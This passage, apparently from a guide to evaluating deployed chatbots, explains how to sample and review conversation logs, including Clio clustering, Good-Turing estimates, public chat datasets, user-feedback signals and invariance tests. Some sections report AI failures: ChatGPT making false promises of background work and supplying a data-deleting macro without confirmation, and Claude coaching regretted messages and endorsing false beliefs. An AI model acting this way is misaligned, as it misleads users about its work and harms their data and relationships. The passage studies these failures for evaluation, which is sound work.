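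Two detectors can also disagree about the same messages. In *WildChat*, Wenting Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two toxicity detectors on the user messages they had collected. Detoxify, an open-source detector, flagged 8.12% of the messages and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers checked messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. Each detector had therefore missed many toxic messages, as would a company that read only what that detector flagged.

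Active learning uses the reviewer's labels to choose which conversations to read next. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) describe an AI agent that groups the conversations and picks examples from each group for a person to label. As the labels come in, the agent updates its list of failure types and looks for similar or different cases. If it looks mostly for similar cases, it will collect many examples of the failures it found first and may never reach parts of the log that contain other types.

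Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random conversations in every batch for this reason. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's conversations contain a failure and that the company's signals flag one in five of those. In a weekly batch of 150 flagged and 50 random conversations, the random ones will contain about five failures, about four of which the signals would have missed. After ten weeks the reviewers will have about 40 missed failures, which may be enough to spot a common cause and design a new signal for it. Reviewers can also use the random conversations, but not the flagged ones, to estimate how many failures the signals miss.

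### Grouping similar conversations with Clio

In a log of 100,000 conversations, a uniform sample of 500 has a 78% chance of missing all 50 conversations in a small, unusual group. Clustering sorts the whole log into groups of similar conversations before anyone chooses what to read. A reviewer who then reads two or three conversations from each group will see some of those 50, as well as some from larger groups, such as 5,000 conversations about pasta.

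Clio does this in four steps. First, a language model summarises each conversation by answering a set question, such as what the user wanted. Second, another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. Third, an algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into k groups. The analyst chooses k, which can be in the thousands. The algorithm starts with k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, a language model writes a title and description for each group based on a sample of its summaries, and Clio arranges the groups under broader headings. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

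Some misuse was visible only across many conversations. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them.

Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation in a sample of 500,000 was, from 1 to 5, and compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, so the researchers looked at the groups where they didn't. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, possibly because CVs contain many personal details, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had also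 often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because the comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, it can't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

To test how well the grouping works, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic. This is good evidence that Clio groups conversations correctly by broad topic, but each topic had nearly 1,000 conversations on average, so the test doesn't show how well Clio would pick out a group of 50 in a much larger log. In a separate check of 200 real conversations, 96% of the summaries were accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

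A summary can also lose the detail that caused a failure. "How long is chicken ok for" might become "the user asks how long chicken keeps", which groups it with clear questions about raw or roast chicken. The group then looks like ordinary food advice, with no sign of the ambiguity that led to the bad answer. Clio lets analysts summarise other aspects of a conversation, such as the user's style of prompting, but they have to think of the right aspect to ask about.

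### Privacy and the smallest groups

Anthropic designed Clio so that most analysts never see a raw conversation. The models that summarise conversations and describe groups of them are told to leave out private details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a final model deletes any description that still contains private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and outside researchers have since studied ways to extract private information from such a system. One of those studies, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would remove.

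The minimum group size makes rare failures harder to find. If a dangerous answer has occurred in 12 conversations, the privacy rules may delete the only group that would have revealed it. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum size and the final privacy check, and limits access to a small number of authorised staff. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say, Clio is not suited to finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

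*Urania* (2025) replaces Clio's tested but informal protections with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. This limits how much the output can change when one person's data is added or removed, usually by adding a measured amount of randomness. *Urania* describes groups of conversations using only keywords that several conversations share. The guarantee makes any one person's conversation nearly undetectable in the results, which protects someone with an unusual problem but also obscures a one-off failure. To find such failures, a company still needs a few authorised people to read individual conversations.

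### Estimating what the sample has missed

However a reviewer groups the conversations, some kinds won't be in the sample at all. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the share of future conversations that will be of a new kind:

share of new kinds ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of conversations in the sample and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it only once. If a reviewer sorts 2,000 conversations and finds 60 kinds that appear only once, the estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%.

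This works because a conversation's kind is missing from the other 1,999 conversations only if that conversation is the sole example. This is true of 60 of the 2,000 conversations, so 3% of them would have been new to someone who had read all the others. The next conversation from the same source should be of a new kind about as often.

The standard error of this estimate is roughly √(n₁ + 2n₂) / N, where n₂ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. If 30 kinds appeared twice, the standard error is √120 / 2,000, or about 0.55 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 2% to 4%.

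Good-Turing assumes that the conversations are independent random draws and that future traffic will have the same mix. A sample of flagged conversations breaks these assumptions, as does one with 40 near-identical messages from the same automated script. Such repeats make kinds that would have appeared once appear many times, so the estimate is too low. It will also be too low if a new feature later brings in new kinds of request.

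The reviewer must also sort conversations consistently. Splitting "storing poultry" into "storing chicken" and "storing turkey" will leave more kinds that appear only once, which raises the estimate. The percentage therefore applies only to a particular way of sorting. The missing 3% of traffic could consist of ten new kinds or several thousand, and the percentage doesn't show how serious they might be.

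The same calculation works for kinds of failure. If each conversation has at most one failure and 12 kinds of failure appear exactly once in the 2,000, about 0.6% of future conversations will contain a kind the reviewer hasn't seen. This estimate can help a team decide whether to keep reading. If 12 kinds have appeared exactly once after 4,000 conversations, the estimate falls to 0.3%.

### Public collections of conversations

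Outside researchers can rarely sample a company's logs, so they rely on public collections. The best known is WildChat. From April 2023 to May 2024, Zhao, Ren and their colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed on two separate screens that their conversations could be published. They collected 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 IP addresses. English accounts for 53% of the turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%.

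LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), it contains conversations with 25 models, drawn from a demonstration of the Vicuna chatbot and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected conversations that people had made public through links on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude between April 2023 and October 2025. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built InVivoGPT, described in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, by paying 300 people to request their full ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them.

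| Collection | Source of the conversations | Conversations | Turns per conversation | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free access in return for publication | 1,039,785 | 2.5 | Technical users, people seeking anonymity |
| WildChat-4.8M | The same service, up to July 2025 | 4,743,336 | 1.7 | As above, plus automated requests |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a demo and a comparison site | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | People testing models |
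| ShareChat | Links that users made public | 142,808 | 4.6 | Conversations people wanted to show others |
| InVivoGPT | Histories donated by 300 paid volunteers | 138,231 | 6.0 | Established, regular users |

Each collection leaves out people who had no reason to take part. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users probably came largely from the IT community, because the service ran on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and demos. Links on Reddit brought in others, and the anonymity may have attracted people with toxic requests. Karnam and colleagues add that people may write differently when they know researchers will publish their messages. InVivoGPT mostly avoids this problem, since its volunteers wrote many of their messages before hearing of the study. But volunteers needed at least 100 conversations over 90 days, which rules out casual users, and 61% were men.

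The collections also have unusual topics. Tamkin and colleagues found that many WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to test what a model could or would do. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, also showed a distinct group of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. ShareChat covers platforms very unevenly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined a version with 94,086 conversations from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude, so an overall result mostly describes ChatGPT.

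Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat-4.8M with ordinary consumer use and concluded that WildChat overrepresents skilled "power" users. Even among people who used the service on ten days or fewer, 14.5% of WildChat conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% on Bing Copilot. Travel accounted for 0.6% on WildChat and 3.2% on Copilot. Bing Copilot was part of a search engine, so its users were not typical of every chatbot either, but the differences are large. Hicke and Tomlinson also found sharp spikes in the later WildChat data, caused by prompts that followed identical templates for tasks such as translation. These prompts look more like software sending requests than people chatting, and the researchers avoided most of them by leaving out everything from September 2024 onwards.

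WildChat conversations are also very short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, used a random WildChat sample in which about 67% of conversations had two user messages or fewer and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Conversations in the InVivoGPT volunteers' histories average 6.0 turns. Those of 300 WildChat users who met the same activity requirement averaged only 2.6, so activity alone doesn't explain the gap. Some of the gap may arise because people use the free service for quick questions and have longer conversations elsewhere.

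A failure that builds up over time, such as forgetting an allergy the user mentioned 15 messages earlier, can't occur in a two-message conversation. About 38,000 of WildChat's conversations (3.7%) go beyond ten turns, and a researcher interested in such failures can sample these more heavily and reweight the result. This doesn't work for tasks that WildChat hardly contains, such as long ones in which a model uses tools. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat predicted many ordinary chat failures in OpenAI's traffic reasonably well, but was much worse at predicting failures in tasks of that kind.

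### Benchmarks filtered for difficulty

Some benchmarks start from real conversations but keep only the hard ones, which changes how often each kind of conversation appears. For example, Zhao and colleagues set aside 14,743 WildChat conversations for WildBench, which tests models on challenging tasks from real users.

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a comparison. Suppose 90% of requests are easy and 10% are hard. Model A fails on 1% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones, while model B fails on 3% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones. On a benchmark of hard requests, B has half of A's failure rate. Across all requests, A fails 2.9% of the time and B fails 3.7%, so users would see fewer failures with A.

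The filter may also remove the inputs that cause everyday failures. For example, a filter that selects challenging tasks would probably discard "How long is chicken ok for" because the question looks easy.

### Conversations missing from company samples

A company's own logs represent its traffic much better than any public collection does, but its researchers don't sample from all of them. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, those who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in. They also excluded deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. Anthropic's published Clio results cover only individual users on its free and Pro plans.

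These exclusions are justified, often by privacy, but they may remove conversations that fail in particular ways. People who opt out or delete a conversation may have been discussing something sensitive, such as an illness. Business users probably ask about contracts and spreadsheets more often, and banned accounts are likely to have sent more hostile messages. A larger sample doesn't help, because it would still exclude these conversations.

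Some chatbots offer temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history, so a sample built from saved histories will miss them too. Someone worried about a rash might choose a temporary chat because the question is private.

Attachments cause a different problem, because a sampled conversation may not include the files the user uploaded. If a user uploads a letter from the tax office and asks "do I have to pay this?", a judge who sees only the text can't tell whether "no" was the right answer. Donors to InVivoGPT had to provide their conversations but could choose whether to include uploaded files, so some of its conversations may be missing them. Dropping every conversation with a missing file would remove much of what people ask about letters, photos and forms.

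A company can work out how much the missing conversations could change its measured failure rate. Suppose that they make up 10% of traffic and that 2% of the rest contain a certain failure. If none of the missing conversations contain it, the overall rate is 1.8%, and if all of them do, it is 11.8%. The true rate is probably much nearer the lower figure, but the company can't confirm that from the sample. To narrow the range, it would need evidence from the missing groups. It could, for example, ask a few business customers or people who have opted out for permission to review some of their conversations.

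## Finding failures inside conversation logs

Someone still has to read the sampled conversations and decide which went wrong. Reviewers don't know at first what kinds of failure to look for, so they usually begin by reading a few conversations closely. They can then search the rest of the log for similar cases, or for signs that a user was unhappy.

### Error analysis by hand

In error analysis, a person reads conversations, writes notes about what went wrong, and sorts the notes into types of failure. The method comes from grounded theory, which social scientists use to develop categories from interviews and documents instead of starting with a fixed list. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend that an expert in the subject read the conversations.

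At the cooking company, the food-safety specialist notes the first failure in each conversation in her own words, such as "gave the time for cooked chicken, but the user may have raw". She focuses on the first failure because it may have caused the later ones. If the chatbot overlooks that a user is cooking for twelve, the quantities, the cooking time and the shopping list will all be wrong, and noting each error separately would count the same mistake three times.

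She then groups similar notes. She might put the chicken note with one about an oven temperature in the wrong unit, under the heading "assumed a detail the user hadn't given". Counting the notes in each group shows which types of failure are most common in the conversations she has read. She keeps reading until new conversations stop adding types or changing the existing ones, which researchers call saturation.

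Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, suggest reading at least 100 varied conversations, and more if new types of failure are still appearing. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of how models handle text presented as an image, used a more exact rule and stopped when 50 errors in a row had added no new type. That rule can still miss rarer types. A run of 50 failures has an 8% chance of missing a type that makes up 5% of all failures, and about a 60% chance of missing one that makes up 1%. If a tenth of the cooking chatbot's conversations contain a failure, the specialist would have to read about 500 to see 50 failures.

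A model can do much of the searching once the specialist has decided what counts as a failure. Husain and Shankar advise labelling at least 30 conversations unaided before letting an AI agent suggest similar ones, and then checking every suggestion. Earlier suggestions can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that take knowledge of the product to recognise. Some participants in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) similarly objected to handing the first stage of analysis to a model, arguing that people who skip it never become familiar with their data.

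A model working alone may also choose categories that are too broad. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag". If the model files these complaints under "performance issues", the developer may not realise that slow replies are a recurring problem. According to *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), earlier automated systems stop after a fixed number of rounds without checking whether new categories are still appearing.

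### How users react to a bad reply

A thumbs-down is the clearest sign that a reply disappointed a user, but the messages themselves contain many others. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort negative reactions into four kinds. After the bad chicken answer, a user might rephrase the question ("how long does uncooked chicken keep?"), say that the answer is wrong, correct it ("no, it's raw"), or ask for missing information ("is that in the fridge?").

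Liu and her colleagues labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. More than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative. The share is probably lower in ordinary traffic, because about two-thirds of the conversations came from a set in which other researchers had already found feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, was poor at detecting feedback. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged had none.

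A complaint does not always mean that the reply was bad. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan, though the first recipe was a reasonable answer to the original request. In their data, a model judged that 48% of the negative feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A person checked a sample of the model's decisions and marked 86% as correct. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with inappropriate requests.

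Complaints can still point to faults that a model judge misses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to improve 1,000 replies that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without it. The larger of two models fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without. A stronger model, acting as judge, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. In the 215 cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time.

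The 34% is uncertain because another model assessed whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its assessments agreed only weakly with a person's. The researchers also ran a cleaner test with errors they had inserted themselves. One kind of error left out a crucial detail, such as the condition in a database command, so that the command would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. In this test, the model's assessments of the fixes agreed well with a person's. The judge still failed to prefer the corrected reply in 45% of the 205 cases where the larger model had needed the complaint to correct the error. A judge that reads only a question and its reply can therefore miss a serious fault that the user's next message would reveal.

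### OpenAI's search for worsening moods

Some users become discouraged or irritated without saying what is wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used these shifts in mood to find failures it had no test for. Reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. In each case, the model considered whether ChatGPT had caused the change, explained what had gone wrong and quoted the evidence. Models then grouped the diagnoses to find recurring problems. OpenAI used only conversations from users whose settings allowed it.

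In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The request did not specify whether to clear particular cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and supplied code with no backup or request for confirmation. The user ran it and was surprised and annoyed to find that all the data was gone. The judge concluded that ChatGPT should have asked what the user meant or chosen a safer method. Sheahan points out that this failure would have been hard to detect without the user's reaction.

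In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours and grew frustrated before ChatGPT admitted that it couldn't do the work. The judge recognised the false promises from the contradictions between ChatGPT's messages. A tester who sent one request and read one reply might have seen only a polite promise and missed the failure.

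Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. These conversations are therefore a better place to look than a random sample, but a reviewer who read only them could miss most violations. If moods worsened in 5% of conversations, and those were exactly twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would make up only about 10% of conversations with violations. Sheahan does not report how often moods worsened, so the real share could be quite different. Length may also explain part of the doubling, since a longer conversation gives the chatbot more chances both to annoy the user and to violate the spec.

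Sometimes a conversation's emotional tone leads the judge to a failure by luck. One user asked ChatGPT to rewrite increasingly desperate messages asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because the messages mentioned distress, and only afterwards noticed the possible scam. It might have missed the scam if the messages had been calm.

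OpenAI also compared three of its models as judges on a mix of real and red-teaming conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at rating their severity from 0 to 7. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, had not been capable enough for the task. The test contained more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, so in a real log, a larger share of even the best judge's flags would probably be false alarms. The number of flags would need correcting before anyone used it as a failure rate.

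To check the whole method, OpenAI tested whether the models could identify known differences between versions of ChatGPT from conversations alone. According to the results, for example, GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, which matched what users and OpenAI had already noticed. This is good evidence that the method detects broad differences between models, but weaker evidence that it detects failures nobody had noticed, because there was no independent record to check those against.

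### Failures that users do not mention

A user who believes a wrong answer usually has no reason to become upset. In 79% of failed WildChat conversations, the user showed no overt reaction, and Potts and Sudhof call these failures invisible. Their judge classed another 12% as visible and 9% as mixed, meaning that the user reacted to some problems but missed others. A search for complaints would therefore find at most 21% of the failed conversations.

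In addition to the confidence trap and the silent mismatch, Potts and Sudhof define several types of failure that develop over a conversation. In a "drift", the chatbot gradually strays from what the user wanted. In a "death spiral", it keeps giving much the same answer despite repeated corrections. It may also contradict itself without admitting the change, or recover only partly from a mistake. The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing although the chatbot doesn't seem to have met the user's need.

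Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, probably because programmers can run the code and see that it doesn't work. The silent mismatch was more closely associated with creative writing. A company that ranked topics by the number of complaints could conclude that its chatbot was worst at programming, when programmers may just be better at noticing its mistakes.

Potts and Sudhof first had two models label whole conversations, but the models disagreed too often, so the researchers split the work into two stages. First, three models tagged each turn with any of 63 signals, such as the chatbot contradicting itself or the user expressing frustration. Then a judge received only a short report on the tags, including where the taggers had agreed, and decided whether and how the conversation had failed.

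The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In a test on 10,000 conversations, the kappa between two judges was 0.62 when they read the conversations and 0.84 when they read only the reports. But both judges received the same reports, so the higher score mainly shows that they applied the definitions in the same way. It doesn't show that the reports were right. At the tagging stage, kappa was only 0.49 for factual errors and 0.20 for unstated assumptions. All these scores measure agreement between models, which could share the same mistakes.

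The walkaway label should be treated with particular caution because people also stop writing when they have what they need. Most of the WildChat conversations had only one user message, so the label often depends entirely on the judge's opinion of a single reply. Two judges who read the full conversations barely agreed on which ones were walkaways (kappa = 0.16). The 79% is therefore better read as the share of failures identified by this judge that drew no reaction than as a measure of how many users left with a bad answer.

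When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 single-message prompts to newer models, the share of failures fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%. Replies that started work without asking for missing information fell from 39.5% to 21.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while replies that delivered more than the user had asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. The taggers agreed poorly on both signals.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was much more capable than the models that wrote the original replies. In the rerun, it judged its own replies and those of similarly capable models, where mistakes may be harder for it to detect. An experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues supports this concern. A model picked the corrected one of two replies 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but 72% of the time when it had needed a hint.

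The 41.7% also doesn't fit well with the 63% failure rate in the main sample. About 63% of the conversations in that sample had one message. If those failed 41.7% of the time, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail to produce the overall rate, so the two samples probably differed in other ways too. The 41.7% is still a fair baseline for the newer models, since those models answered the same prompts.

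### Asking users what happened

Some failures become clear only when the user explains what they were trying to do. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues built a browser extension that collects these explanations (*MonitrLLM*, 2026). Users can submit a link to a ChatGPT conversation with a description, its purpose, a note on how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 26 college students sent 206 reports, and the researchers could retrieve the conversation for 194 of them.

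Two researchers read each student's purpose and note before reading the conversation. They found 45 failures, or about 23%. In 15 of these, ChatGPT had misunderstood the request or answered a different question, and in 10 the student had tried repeatedly without getting anything usable. Seven contained factual errors. In another 11, the student was dissatisfied but neither the note nor the conversation showed exactly why.

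One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The conversation looked productive, but the student wrote in a note that the replies were "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time" and mentioned wrong citations. Ojewale and colleagues say that most of the failures were recognisable only with such notes. This is plausible, but they did not test how many failures a reader would have found without them.

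The ratings alone would have been a poor guide to failures. The average was 4.19, and only 12 conversations received a 1 or a 2, so a reviewer who read just those would have found at most 12 of the 45 failures. Follow-up messages were a better guide, since conversations with at least one follow-up failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those without. A reviewer who read every conversation with a follow-up would have found about 36 of the failures, but would also have read about 83 successful conversations.

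*GAUGE* (2026) found an even weaker link between satisfaction and success in a test where models played the users. Three people rated 150 conversations in which a chatbot had a task to complete. Of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, 57.5% had failed the task, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample. The percentage doesn't apply to real traffic, because the sample was not random and the users were simulated, but it shows that a conversation can seem pleasant to a reader even when the chatbot never did what the user needed.

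Ojewale and colleagues counted a failure only if the student's note or rating suggested that the goal had not been met, so a wrong answer that the student believed would count as a success. Potts and Sudhof's judge could count that answer as a failure, but it could not check with the user whether a strange-looking reply had been useful. The students also chose which conversations to report, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students in general.

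### Evidence that appears late or not at all

A failed conversation may look normal for most of its length. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), Baidya, Liang and colleagues had three models rate how relevant each turn was to the final failure in five collections of dialogues and automated tasks. Between 5% and 11% of turns received a high rating, and the first came on average 59% to 84% of the way through. In the customer-support collection, the figures were 4.7% and 73%. At those rates, a failed support conversation of 20 turns would have about one highly rated turn, around the fifteenth.

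Someone who skims the opening of a conversation could easily miss the turn with the clearest evidence of a failure, and a short summary could leave it out. That turn may also come well after the mistake. For example, a booking assistant might record the wrong date in turn 3, and the customer might find out only from the confirmation in turn 17. A reviewer who wants to note the first failure then has to read to the end and work backwards. The models that rated the turns knew how each conversation had ended, so some of the clues they picked out may have looked unremarkable at the time.

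Baidya and colleagues also trained a small model to give a warning while a conversation is still going on. It gives each turn a risk s between 0 and 1 and a weight π, with the weights adding up to 1. The score for a conversation of T turns is

score = π₁ × s₁ + π₂ × s₂ + … + π_T × s_T

The only label used in training is whether each conversation failed in the end, so nobody has to label individual turns. The model adjusts the risks and weights until the scores match the outcomes as well as possible. In a live conversation the later turns don't exist yet, so a second component estimates each weight from the turns so far. The researchers combined the result with a simpler predictor, and the best accuracy on customer-support conversations rose from about 70% to 81%. The method needs a reliable record of which past conversations failed. A support desk may know whether it solved a customer's problem,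 but the operator of a general-purpose chatbot rarely finds out whether its advice worked.

Conversation logs don't contain evidence of some failures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to a partner or relative. Many of them came back and expressed regret, saying things like "I regretted it instantly". In about 50 other cases, users adopted false beliefs that Claude had supported, such as conspiracy theories, and many appeared to act on them. Most of these users kept their beliefs, and some thanked Claude. The researchers would have missed any regret that users didn't express in the same conversation.

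### Which failures each signal can reveal

Each signal depends on something the user or the reviewer has to notice, which determines the kinds of failure it can reveal.

| Signal | Failures it can reveal | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating | Replies that disappoint the user overall | Errors in a mostly helpful conversation, and flattery |
| Complaint or correction | Errors the user can recognise, such as code that deletes too much | Wrong facts the user can't check |
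| Rephrased request | Misunderstood questions and repeated unhelpful answers | Misunderstandings the user doesn't notice |
| User stops writing | Replies that may have been useless | Any failure after which the user continues, and silence can also mean success |
| Worsening mood | Problems that build up, including some the user never names | Confident errors and harmful advice that the user likes |
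| Outcome note | Replies that looked fine but didn't work for the user's purpose | Errors the user never discovers |
| Expert reading without a signal | Wrong answers that the user accepted | Goals the user never stated, and rare types outside the sample |

A company can find more kinds of failure by combining signals that draw on different people's knowledge. Complaints and outcome notes rely on what users know about their own goals, while an expert can recognise mistakes that users accept.

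Even an outcome note written that evening might have been positive about the raw-chicken answer. The food-safety specialist would recognise the mistake if she read that conversation, but she read only a few.

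## Creating everyday inputs that stress a chatbot

A company that is about to launch a chatbot has no conversations to read. Even after the launch, its logs may contain few examples of some situations, such as a customer who writes half in Portuguese and half in English. Testers can fill these gaps by creating inputs that resemble ordinary use but are more likely than most to cause trouble. But in a pilot run from Singapore, in which specialist firms tested 17 applications, finding or creating suitable test data was a major challenge for 13 of them (AI Verify Foundation, *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems*, 2025).

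### Changing a message but not its meaning

The easiest way to create an input is to alter an existing one. In an *invariance test*, the tester changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the spelling, and checks whether the answer stays the same. She doesn't need to know the right answer, so she can use thousands of unlabelled messages.

The name comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which adapted the idea from metamorphic testing in software engineering. The paper's method, CheckList, includes tests for programs that label text as positive, negative or neutral. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in tweets about airlines, five such programs changed their labels in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases. When they replaced one place name with another, Google's program changed its label in 20.8% of cases. These programs are long out of date, but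 one had scored 94.8% on a standard accuracy test and still changed its label in 6.4% of the place-name cases.

Chatbots need a more careful comparison, because their replies vary even when the message doesn't. The judge first reduces each reply to a decision, such as whether the chicken is safe to eat. The tester then measures how often the decision changes when she simply repeats the original message. Suppose the chatbot says "safe" with probability p for the original message and q for the altered one:

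chance that two replies to the original disagree = 2p(1 − p)

chance that replies to the original and altered messages disagree = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Suppose a cooking chatbot wrongly says "safe" 10% of the time for a clean message (p) and 20% of the time for the same message with typing errors (q). Two independent answers to the clean message will disagree 18% of the time, while an answer to the clean message and an answer to the one with errors will disagree 26% of the time. Only the extra 8 points come from the typing errors. This difference equals (q − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero when p is 50%, whatever q is. A tester who looks only at disagreement could therefore miss a real change, so she should also compare p and q directly.

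Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues ran tests of this kind on medical questions in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They took 61 cases from a set of cancer patients' questions and 147 posts from a Reddit medical forum, and altered each in nine ways. Four models, all now old, answered every version three times. A small model then recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get some other medical resource. The table shows the results for managing at home under five of the alterations, in percentage points above the variation from repeating the original message.

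| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed towards managing at home | Changed that way when the patient needed more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Typing errors made the advice less stable but didn't clearly push it in one direction, since the 1.0 in the second column is well within its margin of error. Writing in lower case changed the advice slightly less often, but most of the net change was towards less care. Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on these questions stayed about the same, so scoring a golden dataset only for accuracy could have missed these changes in advice.

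In a second experiment, with 1,333 written medical cases, every alteration lowered the accuracy of the models' diagnoses, by about 5 to 9 points. Capital letters lowered accuracy about as much as changing the patient's gender in cases where gender was irrelevant. The researchers take the results as a sign that the models are brittle in general, and do not claim that any particular alteration will reliably have the same effect.

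An invariance test is valid only if the alteration preserves the meaning. A model wrote the dramatic versions, which were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. A doctor might reasonably treat "this headache is unbearable" differently from "I have a headache", so some of the 12.9 points may not reflect failures. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), presenting clinical cases as model-written summaries changed people's treatment decisions but not those of other models. An alteration that looks harmless to the tester may remove information a specialist would have used, so it makes sense to have specialists answer both versions too.

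The test also can't detect a chatbot that is consistently wrong. A chatbot passes if it wrongly gives the storage time for cooked chicken whether or not "chicken" is misspelt.

### Dialects, mixed languages and missing details

The same procedure works for dialects and mixed languages if the person making the changes knows how people write in them. Someone who asks "posso congelar o frango after I cook it?" should get the same advice as someone who asks in English. But a model told to imitate a dialect may produce a caricature, and failures on a caricature are weak evidence of how a chatbot would fail real users. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier work in which models associated African American English with racial stereotypes, though they did not test dialects themselves. That earlier work is a good reason to include real examples of African American English in a test.

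Missing details need a different test, because removing a fact can change what a good answer is. If the tester deletes "raw" from "how long is raw chicken ok for", the chatbot should stop giving a single time and either ask which kind of chicken it is or cover both. If it gives the same confident answer as before, it has guessed that the chicken is raw. Ribeiro and colleagues call this kind of test a *directional expectation test*, since the answer should change in a known way.

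*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) tested older models on medical exam questions with some of the patient's information left out. GPT-4o's performance was fairly stable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's dropped more when the patient's medical history was missing. Exam questions have a fixed answer, so a good score may only mean that the model guessed well. A chatbot would often serve a patient better by asking about the missing history.

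### Simulated users

Testing how a chatbot behaves over a ten-turn conversation takes more than a single altered message, so testers can use a *user simulator*, a language model instructed to play the user.

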